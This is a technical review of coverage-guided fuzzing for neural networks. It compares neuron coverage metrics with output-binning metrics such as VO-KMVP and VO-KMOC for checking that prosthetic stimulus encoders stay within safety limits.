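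The factor of four on traffic signs is uncertain. Zhang and Sui also report the gap between the fuzzers at fixed times, and those figures imply that the baseline had found about 40,600 violations after an hour. This is twice its total in the main results, although its whole run should have taken about 45 minutes. If the higher figure is right, batching found less than twice as many violations as the baseline.

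All three fuzzers reached 100% neuron coverage on traffic signs, so neuron coverage cannot distinguish between them. After that, no image could raise coverage, and the search continued only because Zhang and Sui also keep every new violating image as a seed and give a violation ten times as much weight as a gain in coverage when they choose what to mutate next.

This rule probably inflates the totals. The scaled-step version ran 417.9 tests per second for 60 seconds on each of three traffic-sign networks, or about 75,200 tests, and recorded 75,208 violations, so almost every test must have been a violation. By the same calculation, the baseline ran more than 200,000 tests, of which fewer than one in ten were violations. Speed can't explain why the fuzzer that ran fewer tests found more violations, although Zhang and Sui credit the gain mainly to speed. More likely, the batch fuzzer found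 a few easily fooled images early and kept mutating their descendants, while the baseline had to spend a full minute on every image, including the robust ones. The number of specifications with at least one violation would be a better measure.

The method also needs white-box access because it reads neuron activations and uses gradients. On average, half of its mutations use gradients to move each pixel in the direction that makes the current label less likely, 20% push pixels towards the edges of their permitted ranges, and 30% add random noise. Without white-box access, a tester could use only the last two kinds and would need a different coverage metric. Batching doesn't depend on gradients, so anyone who can send many images at once can still benefit from it.

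However, with 60 seconds for the whole batch, Zhang and Sui found fewer violations per specification with 50 images than with ten, and fewer still with 99, because each image went through fewer rounds of mutation. On CIFAR-100, the same-step version found 61,195 violations when the initial step was 5% of the average permitted range, but only 47,887 when it was 50%. All these experiments concern changed labels, so the gains may be different for limits on physical outputs.

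### Signs of a failing run

A fuzzer can run for hours and return a long list of violations without searching much. This is easier to notice when the fuzzer records coverage, the size of the seed set and the number of violations after each round.

If coverage stops rising early, no new images join the seed set unless another rule admits them. If violations keep appearing while coverage is flat, as on the traffic signs, the metric is probably too coarse to guide the search. If violations stop too, the mutations may be too weak, the starting images may be too similar, or the network may have no violations that the search can reach. It's worth restarting with different images before drawing a conclusion.

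The share of mutants that join the seed set can also indicate whether the coverage metric is too fine or too coarse. If nearly all of them join, every small difference counts as new, and the run is effectively a keep-all baseline, but slower because it also computes coverage. In metrics that divide values into ranges, this happens when there are too many ranges. With too few ranges, almost no mutants join, so the fuzzer keeps mutating the starting images and never builds on what it finds.

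A rapidly growing list of violations can be a bad sign, because the violations may be nearly identical. Downing and colleagues give the example of a search that finds one pulse too long for its period and then generates thousands of tiny variations on the same image. One strategy they tested does roughly this by repeatedly making small changes to the seed with the most violations. On scales where most other strategies fell between 0 and 1, it scored 1.60 for the number of violations and −0.78 for their diversity on the retinal encoder. On the cortical encoder it scored 2.80 and −0.94.

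Removing exact duplicates doesn't solve this, because changing a single pixel makes an image count as new. It's more useful to record each violation's starting image, the limit it breaks and the electrodes involved, then group the violations by all three. If 40,000 violations come from one photograph and overload the same electrode, the developer probably has one fault to fix.

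## Neuron coverage and the evidence on it

A white-box fuzzer needs a rule for deciding when a mutated image triggers new behavior inside the network. The usual rules record which neurons, or which ranges of each neuron's values, the tests have reached. The resulting coverage scores are easy to compute, and many researchers expected them to be as useful as code coverage because the two are similar. Experiments since 2019 have cast doubt on that expectation. Most of them counted wrong labels, so it's less clear how far their results apply to tests of whether physical outputs stay within limits.

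### The main metrics

Pei and colleagues proposed the original version in 2017. A neuron counts as covered if at least one test pushes its activation a above a threshold t:

neuron coverage = (neurons with a > t on at least one test) / (all neurons)

Their printed formula has "for all tests" where their description requires "for at least one test". Read literally, it would count only the neurons that every test activates, so adding tests could never raise the score. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) print the correct version in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*.

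With a single threshold, an activation just above t counts the same as one ten times larger. To make finer distinctions, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, recorded each neuron's lowest and highest activation on the training data. They call the range between these values the neuron's major function region and everything outside it the corner-case region. Most of their metrics measure how much of these regions the tests reach.

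For example, take a layer of three neurons, each of which ranged from 0 to 2 on the training data. The tester runs two images and reads these activations:

| Neuron | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| B | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | 1.2 | 2.6 |

Let N be the number of neurons, U the number that some test pushes above their training range, and L the number that some test pushes below it. The same two images then get very different scores:

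| Metric | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, t = 0 | neurons above t / N | 3/3 = 100% |
| Threshold, t = 1 | neurons above t / N | 2/3 = 67% |
| k-multisection, k = 4 | sections reached / (k × N) | 4/12 = 33% |
| Boundary | (U + L) / 2N | 1/6 = 17% |
| Strong activation | U / N | 1/3 = 33% |
| Top-k, k = 1 | neurons ever among the k most active in their layer / N | 1/3 = 33% |

For k-multisection coverage, the tester divides each neuron's training range into k equal sections, here 0 to 0.5, 0.5 to 1 and so on. Neuron A reaches two sections, and B's values both fall in the lowest one. C reaches one section with 1.2. Its other value, 2.6, is outside the range, so it doesn't count here, but it does count for boundary and strong-activation coverage. If these neurons use the common activation function that replaces negative sums with zero, their values can't fall below 0, so L stays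 at zero and boundary coverage can't exceed 50% however many images the tester runs.

The choice of threshold matters as much on real networks. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measured neuron coverage in eight networks on unaltered images, after rescaling the activations in each layer to run from 0 to 1. Average coverage was 85.6% with a threshold of 0 and 1.2% with a threshold of 0.75. A figure such as "80% neuron coverage" therefore can't be interpreted without the threshold and the scaling.

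### The case for looking inside

Ma and colleagues call it superficial to judge a network by its outputs alone. A high score on test images may only mean that they resemble the training data. In their experiments, ordinary test images mostly stayed within the major function regions. Adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool the network, raised most of the coverage scores.

The best argument for using neuron coverage to test safety limits is that unusual neuron activity might be an early sign of an unsafe output. Suppose two images both make a stimulus encoder deliver a total of 4 mA, safely under the limit, but one of them pushes many neurons far beyond their training ranges. A fuzzer guided by total current would treat the two images alike. With a neuron metric, it would keep the unusual one, and a few more mutations of that image might produce a current that no ordinary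 image does.

Pei and colleagues give a different example, a network that sorts pictures into cars and faces. Some of its neurons respond to noses and others to the colour red. If the network was trained on many red cars and no red noses, it might label a clown as a car, and random tests would rarely include a clown. This is a good reason to look for unusual combinations of activations, but threshold coverage doesn't measure combinations. Once a red car and an ordinary face have activated both kinds of neuron, the clown adds nothing to the score and the fuzzer discards it.

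Ma and colleagues also proposed a metric that records combinations. It counts the distinct patterns that the k most active neurons form across all the layers. But almost every image has its own pattern. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, ran 10,000 test photographs through three networks with k = 10 and got 10,000 different patterns from each network. A fuzzer using this metric would keep nearly every input, like the keep-all baseline.

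Evidence for neuron coverage could support any of three claims. The first is that high coverage goes with a more robust network, meaning one that keeps its answer when the input changes slightly. The second is that test sets with higher coverage find more faults. The third is that a search that keeps coverage-raising inputs finds more failures than one that doesn't. One of these claims can be true while another is false, though researchers often treat them as one. For example, a metric could guide a search well for the first thousand tests but be unable to rank test sets once coverage reaches 100%, as it did on Zhang and Sui's traffic signs. The claim about search matters most to a fuzzer's user, but it has had the fewest direct tests.

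### Coverage and robustness

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) compared 100 networks in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 25 on handwritten digits or small photographs, attacked each one with three methods, and produced the other 75 by retraining each network separately on the adversarial examples from each method. They then measured how much of each network the standard test images covered, and used Kendall's τ to compare this coverage with two measures of robustness. The first, the CLEVER score, estimates how much an image must change before its label can change. The second, the Lipschitz constant, limits how fast the outputs can change with the input.

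Threshold coverage correlated negatively with the CLEVER score (−0.16 to −0.29), so networks with higher coverage tended to be slightly less robust. It did not correlate significantly with the Lipschitz constant. Strong-activation coverage was the only metric that correlated positively with robustness, and this correlation was weak and appeared only on the photographs.

These figures are weaker evidence against coverage than they look. Dong and colleagues kept the test images fixed and varied the network, so the correlations mostly reflect how widely ordinary images activate different network designs. A developer wants to know whether testing a given network more thoroughly leads to a better one. Dong and colleagues came closer to testing this in their analysis of retraining, where they compared the coverage that the adversarial examples added with the robustness the network gained from retraining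 on them. They found no positive correlation for any metric.

Pei and colleagues had reported a more encouraging result. Retraining on their generated inputs improved accuracy by up to 3% compared with retraining on the same number of random or adversarial inputs. But they had chosen those inputs to make several networks disagree as well as to raise coverage, so the improvement may not have come from coverage.

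Yang and colleagues tested whether retraining a network on misclassified images works better when those images also raise coverage. The test was part of a replication of an earlier study by Yan and colleagues on four datasets and nine networks. They applied DeepHunter's mutations to one part of the training data at a time, collected the images that the network misclassified, and retrained the network on some of them before moving on to the next part. One version of the experiment used the misclassified images that raised coverage, and the other used those that didn't. The two versions showed no significant difference on any of eleven measures of quality, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487.

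Both groups consisted entirely of failures, so this experiment tests whether coverage identifies the failures that are more useful for retraining. Apparently it doesn't, or only slightly, since a p-value of 0.079 doesn't rule out a modest benefit. The experiment can't show whether coverage helps to find failures.

Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, got a similar result on a harder task, finding people in photographs of crowds. They counted a mutated image as a failure if the detector did much worse on it than on the original. Retraining on these failures improved detection by an average of 26% to 64%, depending on the type of disturbance. They found no evidence that using only the failures that also raised coverage helped. However, they required a mutated image to have higher coverage than its own original, whereas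 a fuzzer requires it to cover something that no earlier test has.

Taken together, the retraining experiments give little reason to expect a more robust network from pursuing neuron coverage.

### Coverage and the number of faults found

Some of the earliest criticism came from Li and colleagues in 2019. According to Pavlitskaya and colleagues, Li's group found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of misclassified natural images in it. Li's group suggested that the metrics were too coarse to pick out adversarial examples and too fine for natural errors, which are rare.

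Harel-Canada and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on adversarial examples. They took two standard attack algorithms, which look for small changes to an image that alter a network's answer, and added a term that spreads activity more evenly across the neurons. They varied the weight of this term and other settings to produce 2,095 test sets of 100 images each. They then correlated coverage with the share of images that fooled the network, for every combination of eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds.

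Only 2 of the 64 correlations were strong and positive, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also went with less natural images in 44 of 64 correlations. All the test sets were the same size, so differences in size could not inflate the correlations the way they could in studies of ordinary code.

The negative correlations can be explained by the limit on how much an attack can change an image, because the added term uses part of that allowance to activate neurons. The average success rate was 65% with no weight on the term and 35% with the largest weight, so making coverage a goal of the attack reduces the number of failures it finds. This doesn't show that coverage is useless as a by-product of random mutation, which doesn't involve that trade-off. Harel-Canada and colleagues similarly warn against making neuron coverage the objective when generating tests, but don't call it useless.

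Testers also use coverage to decide which images to label first. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) reports that ranking images by neuron coverage was neither effective nor efficient for this. The paper proposes a competing method, so its comparison is not neutral.

Surprise coverage, which Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo introduced in 2019, does better on adversarial examples. The tester records the activations that every training image produces, then calculates how far a new image's activations lie from them. This distance is the new image's surprise. In one version, it is the distance to the nearest training image of the same class, divided by the distance from that training image to the nearest one of another class. The tester then chooses an upper limit, divides the range below it into equal buckets, and calculates the share of buckets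 that the tests reach. If the buckets are 0.1 wide, images with surprises of 0.42 and 0.47 fall in the same bucket, and an image with a surprise of 0.91 falls in a different one.

Yuan and colleagues compared 10,000 ordinary test photographs with adversarial examples made from the same photographs. On three networks, the ordinary images reached 146, 253 and 148 buckets that the training data had not reached, while the adversarial examples reached 590, 3,044 and 2,808. Threshold coverage should also have increased more with the adversarial examples than with the ordinary images, but it increased less on all three networks.

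So surprise coverage rises with errors in this comparison. As a control, Yuan and colleagues added adversarial changes to only 1,000 photographs and kept the changes mild enough that the network's answers stayed the same. These harmless images still reached 463, 1,295 and 427 buckets, far more than 10,000 ordinary images did. Surprise coverage therefore seems to measure how much a test set differs from the training data. Such differences often accompany errors, but a high score doesn't mean that the tests have found any.

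### Coverage as a guide for the search

Few studies compare searches with and without a coverage metric using the same number of tests. Random testing did much worse than coverage-guided search in Xie and colleagues' trial, but it may also have lacked the benefit of building up changes over several rounds.

Yang and colleagues compared DeepHunter with two attacks that follow the gradient towards a wrong answer. The attacks produced misclassified images at a significantly higher rate (p < 0.001). A developer with white-box access can therefore probably find failures faster by following gradients than by trying to increase coverage. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage, because the attacks change images specifically to cause errors, while DeepHunter mutates them at random.

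The two methods also found different failures. After retraining on the gradient-based examples, the networks did worse than before on DeepHunter's images (p = 0.024). Yan and colleagues had attributed this to rotations and blurs, which the gradient attacks can't use. Yang and colleagues tested this explanation by limiting DeepHunter to changes in pixel values, and retraining still didn't repair the failures. A tester who uses only gradient attacks may therefore miss some failures, though random mutation without a coverage metric might find them as well as DeepHunter does.

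Yuan and colleagues ran a comparison with a random baseline, mainly to test their own metric, NLC. They argue that neurons in a layer work together, so it makes little sense to count them one at a time. NLC uses two standard statistics. The variance of a neuron's activation is the average squared distance from its mean, and the covariance of two neurons measures how far they rise and fall together. For a layer of m neurons, the score adds up the sizes of all the covariances, ignoring minus signs and treating each variance as a neuron's covariance with itself:

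NLC of a layer = (sum of |cov(i, j)| over all pairs i, j) / m²

The total is the sum over the layers. There is no threshold or number of sections to choose, and large, varied activations raise the score.

In the fuzzing test, they started from 1,000 photographs and gave each metric up to 10,000 rounds or six hours. A mutated image joined the seed set if it raised coverage and hadn't changed too much. The random baseline kept every image. These are the results for one network on small photographs:

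| Guide | Images kept | Misclassified | Share misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (keep-all) | 10,000 | 4,730 | 47% |
| Threshold, t = 0 | 1,817 | 1,063 | 59% |
| k-multisection | 0 | 0 | – |
| Strong activation | 8 | 5 | 63% |
| Top-k | 1,458 | 844 | 58% |
| Top-k patterns | 9,380 | 5,983 | 64% |
| Surprise (distance) | 889 | 743 | 84% |
| NLC | 10,000 | 8,716 | 87% |

Fuzzing guided by threshold coverage found far fewer errors than random mutation, mainly because so few images could raise the coverage. The images it kept were somewhat more likely to be errors. Fuzzing guided by NLC found the most errors, and the images it kept were the most likely to be errors. On ImageNet, it again found the most, with 9,975 errors against 6,448 for random mutation. Its errors were also spread more evenly across the wrong labels.

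The comparison has two weaknesses. In each round, a fuzzer with a metric could try up to 50 mutations until one raised coverage, while the random baseline accepted the first. The fuzzer using NLC may therefore have needed many more tests to collect its 10,000 images. The totals also leave out any errors among the discarded images, though a fuzzer that checks safety limits would record those errors. The table shows that images that raise NLC are more likely to be misclassified, but not how many errors each method finds per test.

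The zero for k-multisection coverage is also suspicious. In another experiment by Yuan and colleagues on the same network, 10,000 noisy copies of 100 photographs raised this metric by 27 percentage points, more than 10,000 real photographs did. It's hard to see why thousands of stronger mutations never raised it.

### What a coverage metric should satisfy

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that NLC isn't really a coverage metric. They say a coverage score should never fall when someone adds a test, should not depend on the order of the tests, and should have a known maximum. Two of the authors, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, helped invent surprise coverage, a rival to NLC, but anyone can check the argument with simple arithmetic.

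Suppose two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10. The mean is 0, so the variance is (100 + 100)/2 = 100. Adding two tests that give +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5, even though the set still includes the first two tests.

Yuan and colleagues knew about this problem, so they update the score only when a test would raise it. The same four tests can then give different scores depending on their order. If +10 and −10 come first, the score reaches 100 and the other two tests don't count. If +5 and −5 come first, it reaches 25 and then rises to 62.5.

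Kim and colleagues measured how much image order affects NLC by shuffling the standard test images 20 times for three networks on two datasets. The gap between the highest and lowest NLC ranged from 0.84% to 10.42% of the highest. Two test sets whose scores differ by 5% may therefore differ only in the order of their images. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to tell what percentage of the testing is complete or when to stop.

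A falling score can also hurt a search, as the clown shows. Suppose a layer has one neuron for red and one for noses, and each gives 2 when it responds and 0 otherwise. A red car gives (2, 0) and an ordinary face gives (0, 2). Both variances are 1 and the covariance is −1, so NLC is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1. The clown gives (2, 2), making it the first image to which both neurons respond. The variances fall to 0.89, the size of the covariance falls to 0.44, and NLC drops to 0.67. A fuzzer would discard the clown, even though Yuan and colleagues designed NLC to capture how neurons behave together. In a layer with hundreds of neurons, an image like this may have other effects that raise the score.

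Threshold, k-multisection and surprise coverage all have the three properties, because they count the covered members of a fixed list and a test can only add to the count. This makes them better for reporting progress and deciding when to stop, but not for guiding a fuzzer. In Yuan and colleagues' test, fuzzing guided by threshold coverage found fewer errors than random mutation. Any fuzzer's results also depend partly on test order, since the seeds it keeps early determine which images it tries later.

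Kim and colleagues also criticise Yuan and colleagues for assuming, when they ranked whole test sets, that sets with more failures or more variety should always have higher coverage. A set of only rare cases might find many faults and still leave most ordinary behaviour untested. But Kim and colleagues accept the design of the fuzzing experiment, so their paper does little to weaken the evidence that NLC is a useful guide.

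### From wrong labels to broken limits

Downing and colleagues write that internal signals often fail to predict anything meaningful about outputs, citing work by Li, Dong and Yang and their colleagues. But none of the experiments described here checked a physical output against a fixed limit. The closest was Harel-Canada and colleagues' test of two steering networks, in which they counted an error when the steering angle moved into a different two-degree band. The correlations between coverage and errors ranged from −0.45 to 0.30 for one network and from −0.10 to 0 for the other, no better than for the classifiers. However, a shift of a few degrees may be harmless, and most violations of a safety limit would require a much larger change.

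There is reason to expect neuron coverage to be better at finding outputs that exceed a limit than at finding wrong labels. A label depends only on which score is highest, so when two scores are close, a tiny change to the image can reverse them while almost every neuron's activation stays about the same. To output a current far above those it produced in training, the network needs unusually large activations in the layer before the output, or an unusual combination of them. Strong-activation coverage in the last few layers might detect this.

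If so, the tester could usually see the same thing in the output, without access to the neurons. A neuron metric would be worth the extra effort only if it identified promising images several mutations before the current began to rise. Guo and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to April 2025, still list the link between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem.

NLC may also have succeeded partly because it measures outputs. Kim and colleagues found that the last layer contributed over 89% of the total score on every network they tried. That layer appears to be the class scores, because Yuan and colleagues' neuron counts for each network differ by exactly 990 between the ten-class and thousand-class versions, the same as the difference in the number of classes. If so, NLC, the white-box metric that did best in their fuzzing test, was mostly measuring variation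 in the network's outputs.

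## Output coverage and how to set it up

If NLC drew most of its score from a network's outputs, a tester might as well measure the outputs directly, without needing access to the neurons. Output coverage does this by dividing the possible output values into ranges, called bins, and counting how many bins the tests have reached. In their 2025 survey, Guo and colleagues found that black-box coverage metrics were still largely confined to image and classification tasks. Downing and colleagues designed six new ones for physical outputs. Of these, they recommend VO-KMVP, which bins the violation proportions, and VO-KMOC, which bins the raw outputs.

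### VO-KMVP: bins for violation proportions

The full name is Violation-Output K-Multisection Violation Proportion. For each safety limit, the tester chooses a minimum and a maximum violation proportion and divides the interval between them into K equal bins. If the limit applies to each electrode separately, every electrode gets its own K bins. A proportion r belongs in this bin, counting from zero:

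bin = K × (r − min) / (max − min), rounded down

Proportions below the minimum go into the lowest bin and those above the maximum into the highest. A bin counts as filled once any test lands in it. If A limits apply to the whole output and E limits apply to each of n electrodes, then:

VO-KMVP coverage = filled bins / (K × (A + E × n))

The retinal encoder has two limits of each kind and 225 electrodes. With K = 10, that makes 10 × (2 + 2 × 225) = 4,520 bins.

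Suppose the bins run from 0 to 2, each 0.2 wide, and a mutated image gives one electrode a charge of 1.075 times its limit. The formula gives 10 × 1.075 / 2 = 5.375, which rounds down to bin 5, covering 1.0 to 1.2. If that bin was empty, the fuzzer keeps the image as a seed. A later image that gives the same electrode 1.10 times its limit adds no coverage because it falls in the same bin. One that gives it 1.25 falls in the bin from 1.2 to 1.4, so the fuzzer keeps it too. A charge of 1.10 on a different electrode would also count as new, so the metric steers the fuzzer toward finding the same kind of violation across the array.

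Each image produces 452 proportions, and each proportion falls in exactly one bin. The first image therefore fills 452 of the 4,520 bins, or 10%, whatever it shows. Each later seed must fill at least one new bin, so a fuzzer that starts from one image can add at most 4,068 seeds.

Very few of those additions can come from the limits on the whole array. Total current has only ten bins, and the first image fills one, so at most nine later images can join the seed set for reaching a new level of total current. A tester mainly worried about total current could give it 50 or 100 bins and leave the electrodes with ten each. The published formula uses the same K everywhere, but the method would work just as well with different values.

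VO-KMVP rewards any test that opens a new bin, high or low, although Downing and colleagues say that it rewards tests that push the outputs towards the safety limits. If the only seed has a total current of 0.62 times the limit, a darkened copy at 0.1 opens a new bin just as a brightened copy at 1.3 does. The search probably moves towards higher outputs because ordinary images fill the low bins early, leaving only the high ones.

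### VO-KMOC: bins for raw outputs

Violation-Output K-Multisection Output Coverage takes no account of the safety limits. The tester first runs the network on a set of profiling images and records the lowest and highest value of each output. VO-KMOC divides each of these ranges into K equal bins:

VO-KMOC coverage = filled bins / (K × number of outputs)

The retinal encoder's 675 outputs give 6,750 bins when K = 10. If an electrode's amplitude ranged from 0 to 1,000 µA on the profiling images, each of its bins is 100 µA wide. The first pulse of 80 µA then adds as much to coverage as the first pulse of 980 µA.

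The definition applies k-multisection neuron coverage to outputs instead of neurons. A close precedent is a 2024 metric by Shi and colleagues, which Guo and colleagues describe. It is for agents that learn by trial and error, and it divides the range of actions an agent explored in training into equal sections.

The two metrics measure nearly the same thing on the cortical encoder. Pulse duration is fixed, so an electrode's charge is its amplitude multiplied by a constant, and the charge bins are rescaled amplitude bins. VO-KMVP adds only the bins for total current and for the number of active electrodes. The retinal encoder sets duration and amplitude separately, so charge depends on both outputs and the metrics can disagree.

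### Combinations that the bins miss

Both metrics bin one number at a time. Suppose three images make the same retinal electrode produce these pulses:

| Image | Duration | Amplitude | Charge / limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 ms | 300 µA | 0.43 |
| B | 0.2 ms | 1,400 µA | 0.45 |
| C | 0.9 ms | 1,400 µA | 2.01 |

Image C leads to twice the permitted charge. If A and B came first, they have already covered C's duration and amplitude under VO-KMOC, so the fuzzer records the violation but doesn't keep C for further mutation unless another of its outputs is new. VO-KMVP bins the charge itself, so C fills a new bin and joins the seed set.

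VO-KMVP also misses combinations of outputs that no limit covers. For example, six neighbouring electrodes may each have reached 0.95 of their charge limit, but in six different images. An image that brings all six to that level at once may be more worrying than any of those, but it fills no new charge bin. If its total current is also at a level already covered, the fuzzer discards it.

Binning all 675 outputs jointly, with ten bins each, would capture every combination but create 10⁶⁷⁵ cells. Each image fills just one of them, so practically every image would count as new. Binning the outputs in pairs reduces this to about 22.7 million cells across 227,475 pairs, which is still so many that most mutated images would probably reach a new one.

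A more practical compromise is to pair settings only within the same electrode: frequency with duration, frequency with amplitude, and duration with amplitude. That takes 67,500 cells, and image C would fill a new cell. Guo and colleagues describe an existing metric, DeepCT, that similarly counts combinations of neurons within a layer, but Downing and colleagues didn't test a combined metric on outputs.

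### Co-domain coverage for classifiers

Joint binning is practical when there are only two numbers to bin. *Robust Black-box Testing of Deep Neural Networks using Co-Domain Coverage* (Gupta, Saha and Rai, 2024) applies it to classifiers, binning the predicted class together with the network's confidence in it. (A function's co-domain is the set of outputs it could give.) The tester makes a grid with one row for each of the N classes and M columns for confidence, each 1/M wide. Each cell holds up to k images.

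In their example, the network labels a photograph of a ship as a truck, with a confidence of 0.689. With M = 10, the column is 0.689 × 10 rounded down, which is 6, the column for confidences from 0.6 to 0.7. The image goes into that column of the truck row. If that cell already holds k images, the fuzzer discards the new one.

Gupta and colleagues define two scores:

cdc = cells holding at least one image / (N × M)

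k-cdc = images in the grid / (N × M × k)

For networks with ten classes, Gupta and colleagues set M = 100 and k = 10, which makes 1,000 cells with room for 10,000 images. The confidences for the ten classes add up to 1, so the highest can't be below 0.1, and the first ten columns of every row always stay empty. If the tester counts those cells, cdc can't exceed 90%. They suggest leaving the empty columns out of the count.

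A very confident classifier often returns exactly 1 after rounding, and 1 × M gives a column just past the right-hand edge of the grid. The code has to put such images in the last column.

The metric doesn't check whether a label is right, but Gupta and colleagues expect it to find errors anyway. They ran a classifier with 94% accuracy on 10,000 test images and found that most correctly labelled images had confidences close to 1, while the confidences of misclassified images were spread over a wide range. Keeping images from thinly populated cells should therefore collect many errors.

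The fuzzer can discard confident errors. A ship labelled as a truck with a confidence of 0.995 goes into the same cell as trucks that the network recognised correctly. Once that cell holds ten images, the fuzzer discards every later one, whether or not its label is correct. Confident errors are arguably the ones that matter most, because a system that refers doubtful cases to a person wouldn't refer them. A tester could allow more images in the high-confidence cells, since Gupta and colleagues note that the limit, k, can differ from cell to cell.

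### Metrics that know the limit and metrics that don't

Downing and colleagues also tried four simpler metrics. Two of them use the safety limits and two look only at the input image. With proportions from 0 to 2, the six compare as follows:

| Metric | What it bins | Retinal bins, K = 10 | Uses the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| VO-KMVP | Each violation proportion | 4,520 | Yes |
| VO-KMVP-V | Only proportions of 1 or more | 2,260 | Yes |
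| VO-VCC | Each proportion as safe or violating | 904 (K is always 2) | Yes |
| VO-KMOC | Each raw output | 6,750 | No |
| I-KMIC | Each pixel's brightness | 10 per pixel | No |
| I-Div-Approx | Each feature from an autoencoder | 10 per feature | No |

VO-KMVP-V does not guide the search until the fuzzer has found a violation. If the seed's total current is at 0.62 of its limit and a brighter copy reaches 0.85, the fuzzer discards the copy, although a few more mutations might have taken it past the limit. VO-VCC has much the same problem. It also counts only an electrode's first violation of each limit, so it does not guide the search from mild violations towards severe ones.

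I-KMIC doesn't depend on the network, and random noise can fill nearly all of its bins. An image of random pixels has a one in ten chance of filling any given bin, so expected coverage reaches 99% after 44 such images, even though the tester has learned nothing about the encoder.

I-Div-Approx uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image into a short list of numbers, called features, and rebuild the image from them. Features describe the content of an image better than separate pixels do. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, in *Input Distribution Coverage*, also measure coverage over an autoencoder's features, but they count combinations of features, whereas I-Div-Approx bins each feature separately. Their method also filters out images unlike the training data, according to Guo and colleagues. Both scores measure how varied the test images are, but two very different photographs may still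 produce almost the same pulses.

The main advantage of the limit-aware metrics is that they measure the sums and products that the limits restrict. Their weakness is that the limit may be wrong. Suppose the retinal charge limit is twice as lenient as it should be, which the measurements in Argus II patients do not rule out. Real danger would then begin at a proportion of 0.5. VO-KMVP has bins between 0.5 and 1, so the search would still explore that region, and the tester could recheck the stored outputs once someone had corrected the limit. Under VO-KMVP-V and VO-VCC, the whole region would count as safe, and exploring it would not increase coverage.

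VO-KMOC can run before anyone has written a limit, and it responds to differences that the limits don't cover. For example, a 0.1 ms pulse repeated 1,000 times a second and a 1 ms pulse repeated 100 times a second both take up a fifth of their period. If their charges are also equal, they fall into the same charge and period bins for that electrode in VO-KMVP. The shorter pulse needs ten times the amplitude, which raises the total current, but the change on one electrode may not move that total into a new bin. VO-KMOC bins frequency, duration and amplitude directly, so it can register all three differences. Registering them only helps if a person later looks at the unusual outputs or writes a limit for them, because the fuzzer doesn't report violations beyond the written limits.

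VO-KMOC also uses part of the search to explore differences that can't matter, such as 80 versus 180 µA on a single electrode. A tester with reasonably good limits should probably start with VO-KMVP and add a run with VO-KMOC to look for harms the limits leave out.

### Setting the ranges

VO-KMVP doesn't need profiling images, because the limit sets the scale, but the tester still has to choose the maximum. With bins from 0 to 2, the top bin holds everything from 1.8 upwards, so a test that reaches 1.8 counts the same as one that reaches 10. A short trial run will show how high the proportions go.

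Putting a bin edge exactly at 1 also helps. With a range from 0 to 2 and K = 5, one bin runs from 0.8 to 1.2. If a safe seed at 0.85 has already covered that bin, the first violation at 1.05 adds no coverage. Any even K avoids this problem for this range.

Different limits may need different bin ranges. The cortical encoder caps charge at about 1.07 times the limit, so with ten bins from 0 to 2, every charge violation falls in the bin from 1.0 to 1.2. The four bins above it stay empty on all 60 electrodes. The number of active cortical electrodes, by contrast, can reach twice its limit.

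VO-KMOC depends a good deal on the profiling images. If they are too similar, the ranges will be too narrow, and many mutated images will produce outputs outside them. A single outlier can make a range too wide. For example, if an electrode's amplitude normally stays below 500 µA but one noisy profiling image drives it to 5,000 µA, all the normal values fall in the first of ten bins. Cutting off the most extreme 1% of the profiling values before setting the range would probably help. Developers can profile on training data, as Ma and colleagues did for neurons, while outside testers need other images.

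Downing and colleagues state that VO-KMVP and I-Div-Approx count values outside the profiled range in the outermost bins. They give no such rule for VO-KMOC. Taken literally, its formula ignores these values, as k-multisection neuron coverage does. If the largest pulse from the profiling images was 1,000 µA, a pulse of 1,400 µA would fill no bin, although it is the kind of output a safety tester is looking for. A pulse of exactly 1,000 µA would also fill no bin, because each bin excludes its upper edge.

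An output that never changed during profiling causes a similar problem. If an electrode was off in every profiling image, its range runs from 0 to 0 and its bins have no width, so no value can fill them. If that electrode later switches on, VO-KMOC doesn't count it.

Counting outside values in the outermost bins solves only part of this, because the bin from 900 to 1,000 µA may already be covered. A better solution is to give each output two extra bins, one for values below the profiling range and one for values above it. For the retinal encoder with K = 10, this raises the total from 6,750 bins to 8,100. This is like adding Ma and colleagues' boundary coverage to their k-multisection coverage.

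### Choosing K

Downing and colleagues describe choosing K as finding a point between two baselines. A very small K behaves like never adding a mutated image to the seed set, and a very large K behaves like adding every one. They tuned K in short pilot runs, judging each value by the number and type of violations it led to, and published the chosen values in their code repository.

The right K depends heavily on how many numbers the metric bins, because a single new bin anywhere is enough for the fuzzer to keep an image. Let q be the chance that a mutation moves any one output into a new bin. If the n outputs varied independently, the chance of keeping the image would be:

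P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With one output and q = 1%, the fuzzer keeps one mutated image in a hundred. With 675 outputs, it keeps 99.9% of them at the same q, and 49% even at q = 0.1%. The real share is lower because an encoder's outputs tend to rise and fall together, but it still grows with the number of outputs. A value of K that is coarse for one electrode can therefore be very fine for the whole array. For a network whose only output is a steering angle, the tester would need hundreds of bins, because K = 10 allows at most nine additions to the seed set after the first image.

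The length of the run matters too. For VO-KMVP on the retinal encoder, the number of seeds that can join after the first image is at most 452 × (K − 1):

| K | Most seeds that can join |
|---|---|
| 2 | 452 |
| 10 | 4,068 |
| 20 | 8,588 |
| 100 | 44,748 |

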